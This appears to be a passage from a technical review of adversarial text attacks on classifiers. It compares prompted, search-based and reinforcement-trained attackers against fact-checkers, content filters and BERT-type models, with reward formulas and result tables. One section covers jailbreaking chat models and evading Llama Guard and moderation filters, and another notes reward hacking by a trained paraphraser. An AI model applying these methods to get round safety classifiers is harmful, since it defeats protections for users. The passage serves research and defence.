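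Which version of TREPAT is better depends on how much a change in wording matters. Przybyła and colleagues score each attack by multiplying its success by two measures of similarity to the original text. Against BERT, the full version, which splits each rewrite into smaller changes, scores higher on propaganda and rumours, while the simple version scores higher on fact-checking and news. Rewriting a whole sentence in a 700-word article leaves almost all the text unchanged, so there is less to gain from splitting the rewrite up. Human raters mostly judged that TREPAT preserved meaning better than the best rival method.

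BERT-ATTACK succeeded on 0% of news articles because ranking the words used up its limit of 50 queries before it could try any replacements. When Przybyła and colleagues had it attack words in random order instead, it succeeded on 11%.

They also varied the query limit, averaging the combined score over all tasks and victims. With 10, 50 or 100 queries per text, both versions of TREPAT clearly beat the attacks that replace individual words. BeamAttack, a word-replacement attack that uses a wide beam search, showed an advantage only at 250 queries. A large language model therefore helps most when queries are scarce, because each of its proposals can change several words at once and still read naturally.

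The language model's size hardly mattered. In a comparison of six models, the smallest, with one billion parameters, scored best on rumours and news. The choice of prompt mattered a little more, and asking for a style unlike the original's worked best. Instruction tuning sometimes hindered the attacks because the models tended to replace crude or sensitive wording with euphemisms that didn't suit the text.

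Unlike the Deceptor attacks, TREPAT needs the victim model's confidence scores to guide its search. Przybyła and colleagues chose this design so that a company could test its own filter with TREPAT, but an outsider, who normally sees only whether a post was accepted, couldn't use it directly.

### Ten queries and a yes-or-no answer

The attacker in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026) had much less access to the victim. It could query the victim ten times per claim, and each query returned only whether the victim judged the claim true or false.

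The attacks targeted four fact-checking systems, which look for evidence about a claim before judging it. Three of them (Verifact, Perplexity's Sonar, and ICL) combine web search with a large language model. The fourth, ClaimBuster, is older and finds evidence by matching words. The test used 500 political claims, most of them false.

The attack uses one copy of GPT-4o to rewrite the claim and another to revise the rewriter's instructions after each failure. In the full version, the second copy is given every earlier attempt and how it failed. A rewrite counts only if it meets the thresholds for two automatic similarity scores, passes a check by GPT-4o that the main assertion hasn't changed, and passes a check that the text is grammatical and readable.

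| System | Rewriter alone | With revision, last attempt only | With revision, all attempts | Best word-substitution attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verifact | 35.9% | 39.6% | 40.3% | 2.2% |
| ICL | 20.1% | 25.0% | 30.4% | 3.9% |
| Perplexity | 14.6% | 18.1% | 20.0% | 1.2% |
| ClaimBuster | 95.0% | 93.1% | 97.0% | 26.6% |

The rewriter alone also had up to ten tries per claim, but its instructions never changed. If the tries were independent, a 1.6% to 4.4% chance of success on each would explain its results on the modern systems. Most of the attack's success therefore comes from repeated rewriting with the same instructions, and revising the instructions adds four to ten points. Bethany and colleagues say revision helps most against the most robust systems, but this is only roughly true, because it added ten points on ICL and only five on Perplexity, which was harder to fool. They ran each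 test only once, so the smaller gains may be partly luck.

We can't learn much about the attacker from the 97% on ClaimBuster, because ClaimBuster often can't find any evidence after a claim is reworded. The study counts the resulting answer of "not enough information" as a mistake.

The rewriter beat the word-substitution attacks by a wide margin, but the comparison was unequal, as Bethany and colleagues say themselves. TextFooler, CLARE and the other two attacks they tested need probabilities, which the fact-checkers don't give. These attacks were therefore run against a surrogate model, a small classifier fine-tuned on similar claims, and their results might not transfer to the fact-checkers. The rewriter could try its texts on the fact-checkers directly and stop when one worked. Ten queries is also very few for a word-substitution attack. The claims averaged 103 characters, or perhaps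 17 words, so an attack like TextFooler would run out of queries while it was still ranking the words.

Bethany and colleagues attribute most of the gap to rewriting whole sentences, citing the rewriter's results without revision. But even without revision, the rewriter had direct access to the victim, so these results don't separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of access. A fairer test would have GPT-4o write its texts against the same surrogate model, or give both kinds of attack a victim that returns probabilities. In TREPAT's tests, where every attack had the same victim and the same 50 queries, whole rewrites beat BERT-ATTACK by 12 to 34 points against BERT. This is a substantial advantage, though on short texts the gap is smaller relative to BERT-ATTACK's own success rate.

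The rewritten claims also may not mean the same thing as the originals. Successful rewrites were between 28% and 54% longer and used more words such as "might", "reportedly" and "potentially". Bethany and colleagues treat these as changes of style, but a false claim that someone did something can become true if it says only that they reportedly did it. GPT-4o's check is supposed to catch this, but no human checked the successful rewrites. The extra complexity seems to help the attack succeed, because when another copy of GPT-4o simplified the texts before they reached the fact-checker, success on ICL fell from 30.4% to 10.6%.

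The attack cost $0.30 to $0.50 per claim, much more than either Deceptor loop. On the modern systems, that comes to about $0.75 to $2.50 per successful rewrite.

### When every rewrite moves the same way

The studies so far suggest that a language model can generate effective adversarial text without fine-tuning if it gets enough tries, but Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues (2026) found a case where more tries hardly help in *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*.

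The target was a BERT-like classifier, fine-tuned on several thousand personal stories to label them as true or made up. It was right 78% of the time. The attackers were Llama 3.3 and several hundred people recruited online. Each attacker rewrote a story to change the classifier's label while keeping the meaning and roughly the same length. They had up to ten tries and received the classifier's label and confidence after each one.

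Rewording hate speech or a political claim can change its correct label. This task avoids that problem because a made-up story is still made up after a rewrite that keeps the events the same.

| Direction | Llama 3.3, plain paraphrase, one try | Llama 3.3, attack, first try | Llama 3.3, attack, up to ten tries | Humans, up to ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up story to look true | 35.4% | 53.8% | 90.6% | 52.7% |
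| True story to look made up | 0.8% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 52.2% |

Llama 3.3 was far better than people at making invented stories look true, but almost useless at making true stories look invented. Pfründer and colleagues also asked the model to reword each story without mentioning deception, and this made more than a third of the invented stories look true to the classifier. So a large part of the model's success came from the way it normally writes, though explicitly asking for an attack did help.

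An analysis of the wording supports this. People trying to make a story look made up reduced features that tend to go with true accounts, such as sensory detail, and added words about thinking. People trying to make a story look true did the opposite. Llama 3.3 added detail and removed words about thinking in both cases, and its rewrites all pushed the classifier towards "true".

Search can't stand in for training if all the model's proposals move in the wrong direction, because it can only choose among them. People could find the right kind of rewrite within ten tries, but the model almost never did with the same feedback.

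The comparison has some weaknesses. Pfründer and colleagues removed the 70 human rewrites that raters judged the worst match for the original story's summary, but removed none of the model's rewrites for that reason. The raters saw only a three-sentence summary, so a rewrite could pass even if it changed smaller details. The comparison also used only one victim model. But none of this could plausibly explain a gap between 4% and 52%.

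The cause is less clear. Pfründer and colleagues suggest that Llama 3.3 has no good model of how liars write, perhaps because its developers trained it to be honest and helpful. That's a guess, since they didn't test a version without that training. They also used only one style of prompt, with no examples. Showing the model a few true stories that people had successfully disguised might have fixed the problem.

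### The missing trained attackers

These five studies vary the instructions, the feedback, the search and the choice of language model, but none of them trains its attacker, so none reports results for a trained version.

Bethany and colleagues decided against reinforcement learning. They say it could need far more than ten queries because it would have only yes-or-no answers to learn from. It would also need examples of successful rewrites to start from, which are what the attack is supposed to produce.

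This is a good argument against training a new attacker for each claim, but a much weaker one against training one attacker on many claims and using it on new ones. The limit of ten queries applies to each claim, so 500 claims allow up to 5,000 queries, and a surrogate model could supply probabilities without using any of them, as in the attack by Zang and colleagues. The lack of examples is also temporary, because the untrained attacker's run produced hundreds of successful rewrites to train on.

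Przybyła and colleagues had already built XARELLO, an attack trained with reinforcement learning to find which changes work on a particular victim. They say this training can greatly reduce the queries needed later, but might not be possible if the victim's owner updates it often. They didn't include XARELLO in their tests of TREPAT, and doing so would not have isolated the effect of training, because the two attacks also differ in other ways.

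The deception study would be a good place to start. Its human participants produced many true stories that the classifier mistook for made-up ones, so researchers could train Llama 3.3 on some of these and test whether its success rate rises above 4.2% on new stories.

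## The same model before and after attack training

Several research groups have tested the same attacker before and after attack training. The gains ranged from less than half a percentage point to about 77 points. They were largest for attackers that only write a batch of rewrites, and mostly much smaller for an attacker that also searches. This suggests that search and training provide some of the same benefit.

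### How an attacker learns from a victim's responses

Most of the attackers below learned from a victim's responses through reinforcement learning. They used policy-gradient methods, which directly raise the probability of outputs that earned a high reward.

Roth and colleagues applied a simple policy-gradient method, REINFORCE, to a T5 model already tuned to paraphrase. For each training text $x$ with correct label $y$, the model samples one rewrite $x'$. The program then measures how far the victim's probability for the correct label, $f(\cdot)_y$, has fallen:

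$$V(x, x') = f(x)_y - f(x')_y$$

and turns the fall into a reward:

$$r(x, x') = \max(0, \min(\alpha,\ \eta\,\delta(x, x')\,V(x, x')))$$

Here $\eta = 35$ scales the fall up, $\alpha = 10$ caps the reward, and $\delta$ is 1 if the rewrite passes every check and 0 if it fails any. There are five checks:

- A model trained to compare sentences must give a probability below 20% that the rewrite contradicts the original.
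- An automatic similarity score must be at least 0.8.
- Another model must rate the rewrite as acceptable English with a probability of at least 50%.
- Its length must be within 30 characters of the original's.
- It can't begin or end with an added contrast phrase such as "however".

Two amounts then come off the reward:

$$R(x, x') = r(x, x') - b(x) - \beta D_{KL}$$

The baseline $b(x)$ is the average reward of 48 rewrites of the same text, which the program recalculates after each pass through the training data. Subtracting it means a rewrite gets credit only for beating the model's average reward on that text. The last term penalises drift from the original paraphraser. For a single rewrite, it compares the log probability under the current model, $\log \pi(x'|x)$, with that under the original paraphraser, $\log \rho(x'|x)$, each divided by the length of the rewrite. The penalty grows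 as the model gives more probability to sentences that the original paraphraser would seldom write, and its weight is $\beta = 0.4$.

Finally, the program adjusts the weights to reduce the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -R(x, x') \log \pi(x'|x),$$

which makes the rewrite more likely if $R$ is positive and less likely if $R$ is negative.

Suppose the victim classifier is 95% confident that a review is positive, and the model's recent rewrites of that review have averaged a reward of 2.5. The table uses the real constants with invented rewrites.

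| | Rewrite A | Rewrite B | Rewrite C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's confidence in "positive" | 75% | 40% | 40% |
| Checks | Passes all | Passes all | Too dissimilar |
| Reward $r$ | 35 × 0.20 = 7.0 | 35 × 0.55 = 19.25, capped at 10 | 0 |
| Minus baseline | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minus drift penalty | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 | 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4 | 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 |
| Result $R$ | 4.3 | 7.1 | −2.7 |

If rewrite A has a log probability of −1.2 per token, its loss is 4.3 × 1.2 = 5.16, and the update reduces this loss by making A more likely. Rewrite C fooled the victim as much as B did, but the update makes C less likely because it failed a check.

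Rewrite A earns a good reward although the victim still gets the label right. This matters early in training, when few rewrites change the label and the model would otherwise have little to learn from. But the reward is capped at 10, and any fall in confidence of 29 points or more reaches the cap, so cutting the confidence from 95% to 66% earns the same reward as changing the label.

### A paraphraser before and after training

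Roth and colleagues trained one attacker on 2,972 short extracts from film reviews and another on 1,370 sentences of financial news, then tested them on 359 and 159 new texts respectively. Each attacker wrote 48 rewrites per text, without using the victim's responses to guide later ones. The untrained paraphraser was tested against the same victims, with the same checks and number of rewrites, so the before-and-after comparison is fair.

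They also varied the decoding method, the procedure for turning a model's probabilities into sentences. Sampling draws each token at random from the likely ones. Beam search, which doesn't involve the victim here, keeps the 48 most probable partial sentences at each step and returns roughly the most probable rewrites. Two other versions of beam search divide the partial sentences into 6 or 48 groups and push the groups to differ from each other. The temperature in the table controlled how random the rewrites were during training.

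| Texts and attacker | Sampling | Beam search | Beam search, 6 groups | Beam search, 48 groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Films, untrained | 30.6% | 14.5% | 20.6% | 24.5% |
| Films, trained at temperature 0.85 | 41.8% | 85.5% | 43.2% | 66.0% |
| Films, trained at temperature 1.15 | 46.8% | 85.5% | 57.7% | 37.3% |
| Finance, untrained | 20.8% | 11.3% | 13.2% | 21.4% |
| Finance, trained at temperature 0.85 | 72.3% | 82.4% | 79.3% | 76.1% |
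| Finance, trained at temperature 1.15 | 83.6% | 88.1% | 79.9% | 77.4% |

Training raised the success rate in all 16 comparisons, but the gain depended heavily on the decoding method. On film reviews, the gain was 71 points with beam search and at most 16 with sampling.

Beam search exaggerates the gain from training because it suits the trained model much better than the untrained one. It was the untrained paraphraser's worst decoding method on both datasets, probably because that model's most likely outputs stay close to the original text. After training, the most likely outputs are the ones that earned rewards. Someone using the untrained paraphraser would choose a better method, so it's fairer to compare the models using the best method for each. Success then rises from 30.6% to 85.5% on film reviews and from 21.4% to 88.1% on financial news, which are still very large gains of 55 and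 67 points.

The weak result for sampling on film reviews may have a different cause. The trained models produced fewer distinct rewrites with sampling than with the other methods, and Roth and colleagues suspect that training concentrates the probability on a few tokens. When many of the 48 samples are duplicates, the attack has fewer different rewrites to try. But sampling worked well on financial news, so this can't be the whole explanation.

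### Lucky runs, and two sets of figures

Each trained result in the table comes from the best of three training runs that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices made during training. Roth and colleagues chose the best run using validation texts separate from the test texts. They report large differences between seeds and say that some models failed to train properly. The table therefore shows what an attacker can achieve by training three times and keeping the best model, and a single run would often do worse.

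The paper also gives inconsistent figures for its highest success rates. Its text reports 61.9% for film reviews and 82.0% for financial news, both with beam search, while its table reports 85.5% and 88.1%. The higher figures are more likely to be right. They appear again where the paper compares its attack with others, and if the lower ones were correct, beam search wouldn't be the best method, since other entries in the table reach 66.0% and 83.6%. The lower figures may be left over from an earlier draft. Even if they were right, training would still have raised success by 31 percentage points on film reviews and 61 on financial news, comparing each model's best result.

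*A Multi-Faceted Reward for Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Roth, Jauregi Unanue and colleagues, 2022), an extended abstract of the same work, describes stopping the training when performance on the test set dropped, which would make the test results look slightly too good. The 2024 paper uses the validation texts to decide when to stop.

A third experiment averaged its results over three seeds, which makes them less dependent on a lucky run. It used TREC, a dataset of questions that a classifier sorts into six types by the kind of answer they need, such as a place or a person. With beam search, attack training raised the success rate from 42.2% to 95.8% against a BERT classifier, and from 47.4% to 97.9% against DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT. Against BERT, the average number of successful rewrites per question rose from 1.9 to 26.6 out of 48.

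More tries probably wouldn't have helped the untrained model much, because its successes were concentrated on the easier questions. It averaged 1.9 successes in 48 rewrites per question, or about 4% per rewrite. If every rewrite of every question had that chance independently, at least one of the 48 would succeed on about 86% of questions, but the model succeeded on only 42.2%. The imaginary attacker B's success rate levelled off at one half for the same reason. After training, the model also succeeded on harder questions.

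Some of these successes are doubtful because the rewrite may have changed the correct label. In one published example, "Where does one find Rider College?" became "How does one find Rider College?", and the victim model classified the new question as asking for an abbreviation. That is wrong, but the new question arguably doesn't ask for a place either. On financial news, human judges found that 59% of the trained model's texts kept their original label, compared with all of the untrained paraphraser's.

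### What the paraphraser learned to do

Besides paraphrasing, the model tried swapping synonyms, shuffling phrases, changing capital letters, cutting sentences short, padding them with repeated words, and inserting phone numbers during training. Some of these tactics exploited gaps in the checks, a problem known as reward hacking. Roth and colleagues added the rules on length and contrast phrases because earlier versions of the model had learned to write very short sentences or soften a review by adding "nonetheless".

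The trained model also tends to reuse the same phrases when it rewrites many different texts. This is an advantage for making attacks, because what worked on one review may work on the next, while a search starts over each time. It is less useful for finding a classifier's full range of weaknesses. Maciąg's thesis (2024), *Fast, fluent, fooling. Teaching machines to mislead text classifiers*, found the same tendency in trained paraphrasing attackers, whose narrow range of rewrites made their texts less useful for retraining the victim classifier. The thesis also found that standard similarity measures often miss negation and contradiction, so an attacker can earn rewards by reversing a text's meaning.

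### Other attackers that write without searching

The basic method predates its use on pretrained models. Vijayaraghavan and Roy (2019), in *Generating Black-Box Adversarial Examples for Text Classifiers Using a Deep Reinforced Model*, trained a recurrent network, an older type of model, to produce paraphrases and misspellings, then trained it further against a victim classifier. Its texts reduced a film-review classifier's accuracy from 90% to about 56% before the further training and to 18.5% after it. On news topics, accuracy fell from 89% to about 59% before and to 25% after. The network had no general pretraining like that of BERT and T5, so these results are better evidence about the training method than about what pretrained models need.

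In *Finding a Needle in the Adversarial Haystack*, Kassem and Saad (2024) made a comparison closer to that of Roth and colleagues. They tuned FLAN-T5, a version of T5 trained to follow instructions, on about 77,000 pairs of paraphrases. They then trained it against each of five classifiers with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a policy-gradient method that limits how far each update can move the model. Half of the reward depends on how low the classifier's confidence in the correct label is, and half on whether another model classifies the original and the rewrite as implying each other.

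Adding the two parts of the reward is riskier than withholding the reward whenever a check fails, because an exact copy of the text earns about half the maximum, and so does an unrelated sentence that completely fools the victim model. Maciąg suggests a weighted harmonic mean instead, which stays low unless both parts are high.

| Victim | Accuracy on untrained paraphraser's texts | Accuracy on trained paraphraser's texts |
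|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 64.4% | 34.8% |
| BERT-large | 64.9% | 41.5% |
| RoBERTa-base | 67.5% | 37.3% |
| RoBERTa-large | 89.8% | 40.3% |
| DeBERTa-large | 63.4% | 34.7% |

The drops of 23 to 50 points look as impressive as the T5 results. Their direction is probably right, but their exact sizes aren't reliable because the two columns may not cover the same datasets. In a related experiment, Kassem and Saad left out the untrained paraphraser on several datasets because its rewrites failed their similarity filter. For RoBERTa-large, the missing datasets include a five-way sentiment task on which the classifier is only 58% accurate without any attack. If the 89.8% figure also leaves out that task, much of the 50-point drop comes from the difference in datasets rather than from training. Training also failed completely once, against BERT-base on hate speech, where the attacker's reward stayed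 very low.

The only comparison here with a prompted large language model showed a much smaller gain. *Adversarial Distilled Retrieval-Augmented Guarding Model for Online Malicious Intent Detection* (2025) used PPO to train a language model without safety training to attack a guard model that screens chatbot requests. This raised the attacker's success rate by about 6% compared with prompting alone. The reward may partly explain the small gain, because it is zero unless the guard model's label changes, so the attacker learns nothing from near misses. Another possible reason is that a large model with a good prompt already does much of what a small paraphraser has to learn. The paper covers this training in a short appendix that gives neither the success rates nor the number of tries allowed, so the result is inconclusive.

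### Training an attacker that already searches

RL-ATTACK, by Chen and colleagues, replaces tokens instead of rewriting sentences. It uses BERT as the attacker and keeps the main network frozen. Training changes only a small final layer, which turns BERT's internal representation of each position into probabilities for replacement tokens.

In training, the program replaces tokens at a few random positions with samples from the attacker. The reward is the fall in the victim's confidence, and the update multiplies it by the log probability of the chosen tokens, as in REINFORCE but without a baseline or a drift penalty. The design allows for a similarity reward, but the final version gives it no weight. The text stays similar mainly because the attack is limited to three tokens.

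During an attack, the program targets the three tokens that most affect the victim model's output. It runs nearly the same greedy search as BERT-ATTACK, with up to 40 replacements for each token. The attacker without attack training is ordinary BERT using the same search.

| Dataset | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, trained (standard error) | Queries, untrained and trained | Similarity, untrained and trained |
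|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 5.73% | 2.03% (0.54) | 18 and 13 | 0.60 and 0.65 |
| MNLI, matched | 3.00% | 0.90% (0.30) | 14 and 15 | 0.58 and 0.70 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 2.10% | 0.80% (0.28) | 32 and 16 | 0.63 and 0.73 |

(The mismatched part of MNLI uses kinds of writing that don't appear in the training data.)

The gains, between 1.3 and 3.7 points, are small but unlikely to be due to chance. Chen and colleagues give standard errors only for the trained attacker, but if the untrained attacker's were about the same size, each difference would be more than three times its standard error. Training also made the texts more similar to the originals, perhaps because the trained attacker needed to change fewer tokens before it succeeded.

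A text can be similar to the original without being readable, and the attack doesn't check grammar. One successful attack replaced the full stop at the end of a sentence with a "g", turning "people." into "peopleg". A reader would probably take this as a typo, but it is a different kind of adversarial text from a paraphrase, and allowing such changes makes it easier for an attack to succeed.

### Six tests on chat models

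Chen and colleagues also used RL-ATTACK on chat models to try to make them answer harmful requests they should refuse. They trained the attacker on Llama Guard 4, a classifier that identifies unsafe prompts, rather than on the chat models themselves. They then used it against three chat models, and either Llama Guard 4 or OpenAI's moderation service judged the responses. Post-attack accuracy here is the share of responses that the judge classified as safe.

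| Judge | Chat model | Untrained | Trained (standard error) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Llama 2 7B | 87.0% | 82.0% (3.8) | 5.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 15.5% | 11.5% (3.3) | 4.0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | GPT-5.4-mini | 97.7% | 92.6% (2.6) | 5.1 |
| OpenAI moderation | Llama 2 7B | 85.3% | 81.0% (3.7) | 4.3 |
| OpenAI moderation | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 61.5% | 42.0% (4.9) | 19.5 |
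| OpenAI moderation | GPT-5.4-mini | 84.4% | 84.0% (3.7) | 0.4 |

Only the gain of 19.5 points is clearly larger than chance would produce. Four of the other gains are between one and two times the trained attacker's standard error, and the untrained attacker's score is also uncertain. The gain of 0.4 points is effectively zero.

All six tests favour the trained attacker, which is some evidence of a real effect. If training did nothing, six independent tests would all favour the trained attacker about once in 64 times, but these tests aren't independent because they share the same requests, three chat models and training data. Training probably gives a small average benefit, but the size for any one chat model is uncertain.

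The choice of attacker can matter more than whether it has had attack training. In the same tests, Chen and colleagues ran PAIR, in which a language model without attack training repeatedly paraphrases the request. Judged by Llama Guard 4, GPT-5.4-mini stayed safe on 77.6% of requests under PAIR, compared with 92.6% under the trained BERT attacker. PAIR did slightly better than the BERT attacker in one other test and worse in the remaining four. PAIR's prompts were much less similar to the originals, with similarity scores of 0.44 to 0.60, compared with at least 0.96 for the BERT attacker's, so the two attacks weren't under the same limits.

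The attacker's results depended on the training settings, as the paraphraser's did on the seed. Chen and colleagues tried 99 combinations of settings and found none that was consistently best. They compared the attacker before and after training for six of these combinations. The victim's post-attack accuracy fell from 18% to 2% in the best case and from 16% to 15% in the worst. Their development set of 50 prompts did little to distinguish good attackers from bad ones. Four attackers that scored the same on it left the victim with between 2% and 22% accuracy on other prompts.

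### Tuning the model for one text at a time

DILMA has features of both training and search. In *A Differentiable Language Model Adversarial Attack on Text Classifiers*, Fursov, Zaytsev and colleagues (2021) pretrained a masked language model, then tuned it separately for each text they wanted to attack, resetting the weights to their pretrained values before each new text.

The victim is a RoBERTa classifier, but the tuning relies on a surrogate model, an LSTM classifier trained on half of the same data. The attack samples an altered text $x'$ and computes the loss

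$$L = \beta\,(1 - DL(x', x))^2 - \log(1 - C_y(x')),$$

where $C_y$ is the surrogate's probability for the correct label and $DL$ is a neural network's estimate of how many words have changed. The loss is lowest when a change of about one word makes the surrogate confident in a wrong label. One version of the attack leaves out the part about the number of changes.

A policy-gradient method treats the victim as a black box and needs only its score for each text. DILMA instead follows gradients back through the surrogate to the attacker's weights, which shows directly how to change each weight. Picking a word is a discrete choice that would normally block these gradients, so DILMA uses a smooth approximation of it. After several updates, DILMA uses the surrogate to select one altered text and gives that text to the real victim.

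Fursov and colleagues compare DILMA with an untuned baseline, SamplingFool, which samples altered texts from the same pretrained model without changing its weights. The table shows the RoBERTa classifier's accuracy.

| Dataset | No attack | Untuned sampling | Tuned | Tuned, with limit on changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News topics | 95% | 89% | 82% | 86% |
| Requests to a digital assistant | 89% | 64% | 57% | 58% |
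| SST-2 film reviews | 94% | 72% | 57% | 53% |
| Rotten Tomatoes film reviews | 89% | 82% | 77% | 76% |

Accuracy fell by a further 3 to 19 points with tuning. These moderate gains are larger than most of RL-ATTACK's and smaller than most of the paraphraser's, but they may not all come from tuning. DILMA generates several texts after every update and uses the surrogate to choose among all of them. The paper doesn't state that SamplingFool has as many candidates or uses the surrogate in the same way. If SamplingFool lacks either, some of the gain comes from extra search on the surrogate, and an untuned model with the same number of candidates might have achieved part of it.

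Some of the tuned model's texts also changed the correct label. The loss penalises the number of changed words but has no term for preserving meaning. One published example turns "flat, misguided comedy" into "witty and misguide good comedy", which a classifier could reasonably label positive.

### Can search replace training?

There is a good theoretical reason to expect search and training to overlap. If training maximises the average reward minus $\beta$ times the drift from the original model, and we ignore the division by length, the best possible attacker is

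$$\pi^*(x'|x) \propto \rho(x'|x)\, e^{r(x, x')/\beta}.$$

This is the original model with the probability of each rewrite raised or lowered according to its reward. With $\beta = 0.4$, earning two points more than another rewrite multiplies a rewrite's probability relative to the other by about 150. A search also starts from the original model's proposals and favours those that make the victim model perform worse. It does this for each text during the attack, whereas training does it beforehand and stores the result in the weights.

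The results so far seem to fit. Training added 55 and 67 percentage points to the success of the paraphraser, which doesn't search, but less than 4 points to RL-ATTACK's success on classifiers. Percentage points make this contrast look stronger than it is, though. Untrained BERT with a search failed on only 5.7% of SNLI texts, so training couldn't have added more than 5.7 points there. The contrast looks different when measured by the share of these remaining failures that training eliminated.

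| Test | Texts surviving the untrained attacker | Texts surviving the trained attacker | Survivors eliminated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paraphraser, films, sampling | 69.4% | 53.2% | 23% |
| Paraphraser, films, beam search | 85.5% | 14.5% | 83% |
| Paraphraser, finance, beam search | 88.7% | 11.9% | 87% |
| Paraphraser, questions, beam search | 57.8% | 4.2% | 93% |
| RL-ATTACK, SNLI | 5.7% | 2.0% | 65% |
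| RL-ATTACK, MNLI matched | 3.0% | 0.9% | 70% |
| RL-ATTACK, MNLI mismatched | 2.1% | 0.8% | 62% |

By this measure, RL-ATTACK's attacker learned a good deal from training even though it already had a search, but it had very little room left to improve. It had more room against the chat models, most of which resisted the untrained attacker on more than 80% of requests, yet training added only a few points. The attacker had trained on a safety classifier, not on the chat models, so what it learned may not have carried over well.

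The two studies differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of search. One attacker rewrites whole sentences and the other changes up to three tokens. Roth and colleagues trained the full model and rejected texts that failed any of five checks, while Chen and colleagues trained about half a percent of theirs and had no such filter. The studies also used different victim models and texts.

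Roth and colleagues' results alone provide a better test. They ran several search-based attacks against the same victim models as their paraphraser, with the same five checks. The table gives success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets.

| Attack | Films | Finance | Questions (BERT victim) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser, beam search decoding | 14.5% (48) | 11.3% (48) | 42.2% (48) |
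| Untrained masked model, light search | 65.2% (53) | 60.4% (76) | 88.5% (32) |
| Untrained masked model, heavy search | 93.9% (976) | 91.2% (1,331) | 91.2% (150) |
| Trained paraphraser | 85.5% (48) | 88.1% (48) | 95.8% (48) |

The light search is a version of BAE, and the heavy one is a beam search that can replace, add or delete words. With the heavy search, the model without attack training beat the trained paraphraser on film reviews and financial news, but it needed 20 and 28 times as many queries, respectively. With the light search, which used closer to the paraphraser's number of queries, it fell behind by 20 points on film reviews, 28 on financial news and 7 on questions. So search can replace attack training on these victims if queries are plentiful, but only part of it when they are scarce.

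The query counts understate the trained paraphraser's advantage. The searches generally stop at the first success, whereas the paraphraser always used all 48 queries and found an average of 20 successful rewrites per film review and 28 per financial sentence. It would usually have needed far fewer queries if it had stopped at the first success. However, the counts exclude the queries used in training.

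A serious weakness of this test is that the searching attacks used a different language model from the paraphraser and changed individual words. Some of the gap at around 50 queries may therefore come from rewriting whole sentences. To control for this, a study would need to run the same paraphraser trained and untrained, each with and without a search guided by the victim. None of these studies has tested all four combinations. Przybyła and colleagues' TREPAT method, which splits rewrites into small edits and searches over them, would suit such an experiment well.

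Even where a heavy search matches the trained paraphraser's results, the paraphraser requires less information from the victim model during an attack. A guided search requires the victim's confidence values for each text it works on, while the paraphraser requires them only during training. After that, the attack only requires checking whether the label has changed.

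## Training on collected attacks, and transfer to new victims

Roth and colleagues trained each paraphraser against one victim model and tested it on the same model. An attacker who can't query the victim in advance needs texts that work on a model not used to produce them. One way is to train a language model on a large collection of past attacks and hope that what fooled many old classifiers also fools a new one.

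### How researchers measure transfer, and why it happens

Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate. If $P$ examples fool the source model, which the attacker worked with, and $Q$ of those also fool the new target, then

$$\text{FR} = \frac{Q}{P}.$$

The fooling rate leaves out every text on which the attack failed against the source model. An attack that fools the source model on 20 of 100 texts, and the target model on 18 of those 20, has a fooling rate of 90% but produces only 18 texts that fool both. Papers on text attacks sometimes report this rate and sometimes report successes as a share of all texts, so their numbers can't be compared directly.

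Transfer seems to happen because classifiers come to rely on many of the same words. Lv, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *CT-GAT*, masked each word of a sentence in turn, listed the 20% of words whose loss hurt a classifier's confidence most, and compared the lists of different classifiers. Their measure is the number of shared words divided by the number of words on either list. Random lists scored 0.125, while BERT and RoBERTa scored 0.508, which means they shared about two-thirds of their words. Classifiers trained on different datasets scored between 0.27 and 0.52. (The paper also gives exactly 1.000 for RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model. Two different models would hardly agree on every word, so this is probably an error.)

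### Learning from pairs of texts

Lv and colleagues trained BART on pairs of texts, to turn each original into an altered version that had already fooled some classifier. This supervised training adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \sum_i \log P_\theta(u_i \mid u_{<i}, x),$$

summed over all pairs. Here $x$ is the original text, $u_i$ is token number $i$ of the adversarial version, and $u_{<i}$ stands for the tokens before it.

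One attack changed the review "the acting is amateurish" to "the acting is aateurish" to make a classifier label it positive. Suppose BART initially gives the four words of the altered version probabilities of 0.95, 0.90, 0.95 and 0.01 (invented values, with the misspelling treated as a single token). The logarithms add up to −4.8, and the misspelling accounts for −4.6 of that. Training therefore adjusts the weights mostly to make the misspelling more probable. If training raises its probability to 0.20, the sum improves to −1.8.

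Unlike reinforcement learning, this training needs no victim model while it runs. But its objective has no term for meaning, similarity or the correct label, so BART learns to imitate whatever is in the collection. Lv and colleagues rely on the original attacks having kept their changes small.

They used TCAB, a collection that Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) built to help defenders recognise which attack produced a text. Asthana's team ran twelve attacks, including BAE, TextFooler and several that misspell words, on BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet classifiers. They used six datasets, three for sentiment and three for abusive language. Each attack could make at most 500 queries per text, and TCAB contains all 1,504,607 successful attacks.

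Many of these successes are bad examples to learn from. Another attack on the same review changed "amateurish" to "enthusiastic", and TCAB includes that as a success too. Asthana and colleagues had crowd workers rate a sample, and the ratings matched the original label for only 51% of the sentiment texts and 81% of the abusive ones. About three-quarters of the collection is sentiment data, so if the sample is representative, roughly 40% of the pairs would train an attacker to make edits that change the correct label.

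### CT-GAT on ten datasets

Lv and colleagues tested the trained BART, which they call CT-GAT, on BERT classifiers for ten security-related datasets. Two of these cover toxic language, as half of TCAB's datasets do. The other eight cover tasks not in TCAB, such as detecting spam or sensitive company information. The victims returned only labels. CT-GAT kept writing altered versions until one worked, without using the failures to guide later attempts.

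The table shows success rates, with the average number of queries in brackets. The "words only" attacker is the same model trained only on the TCAB attacks that change whole words.

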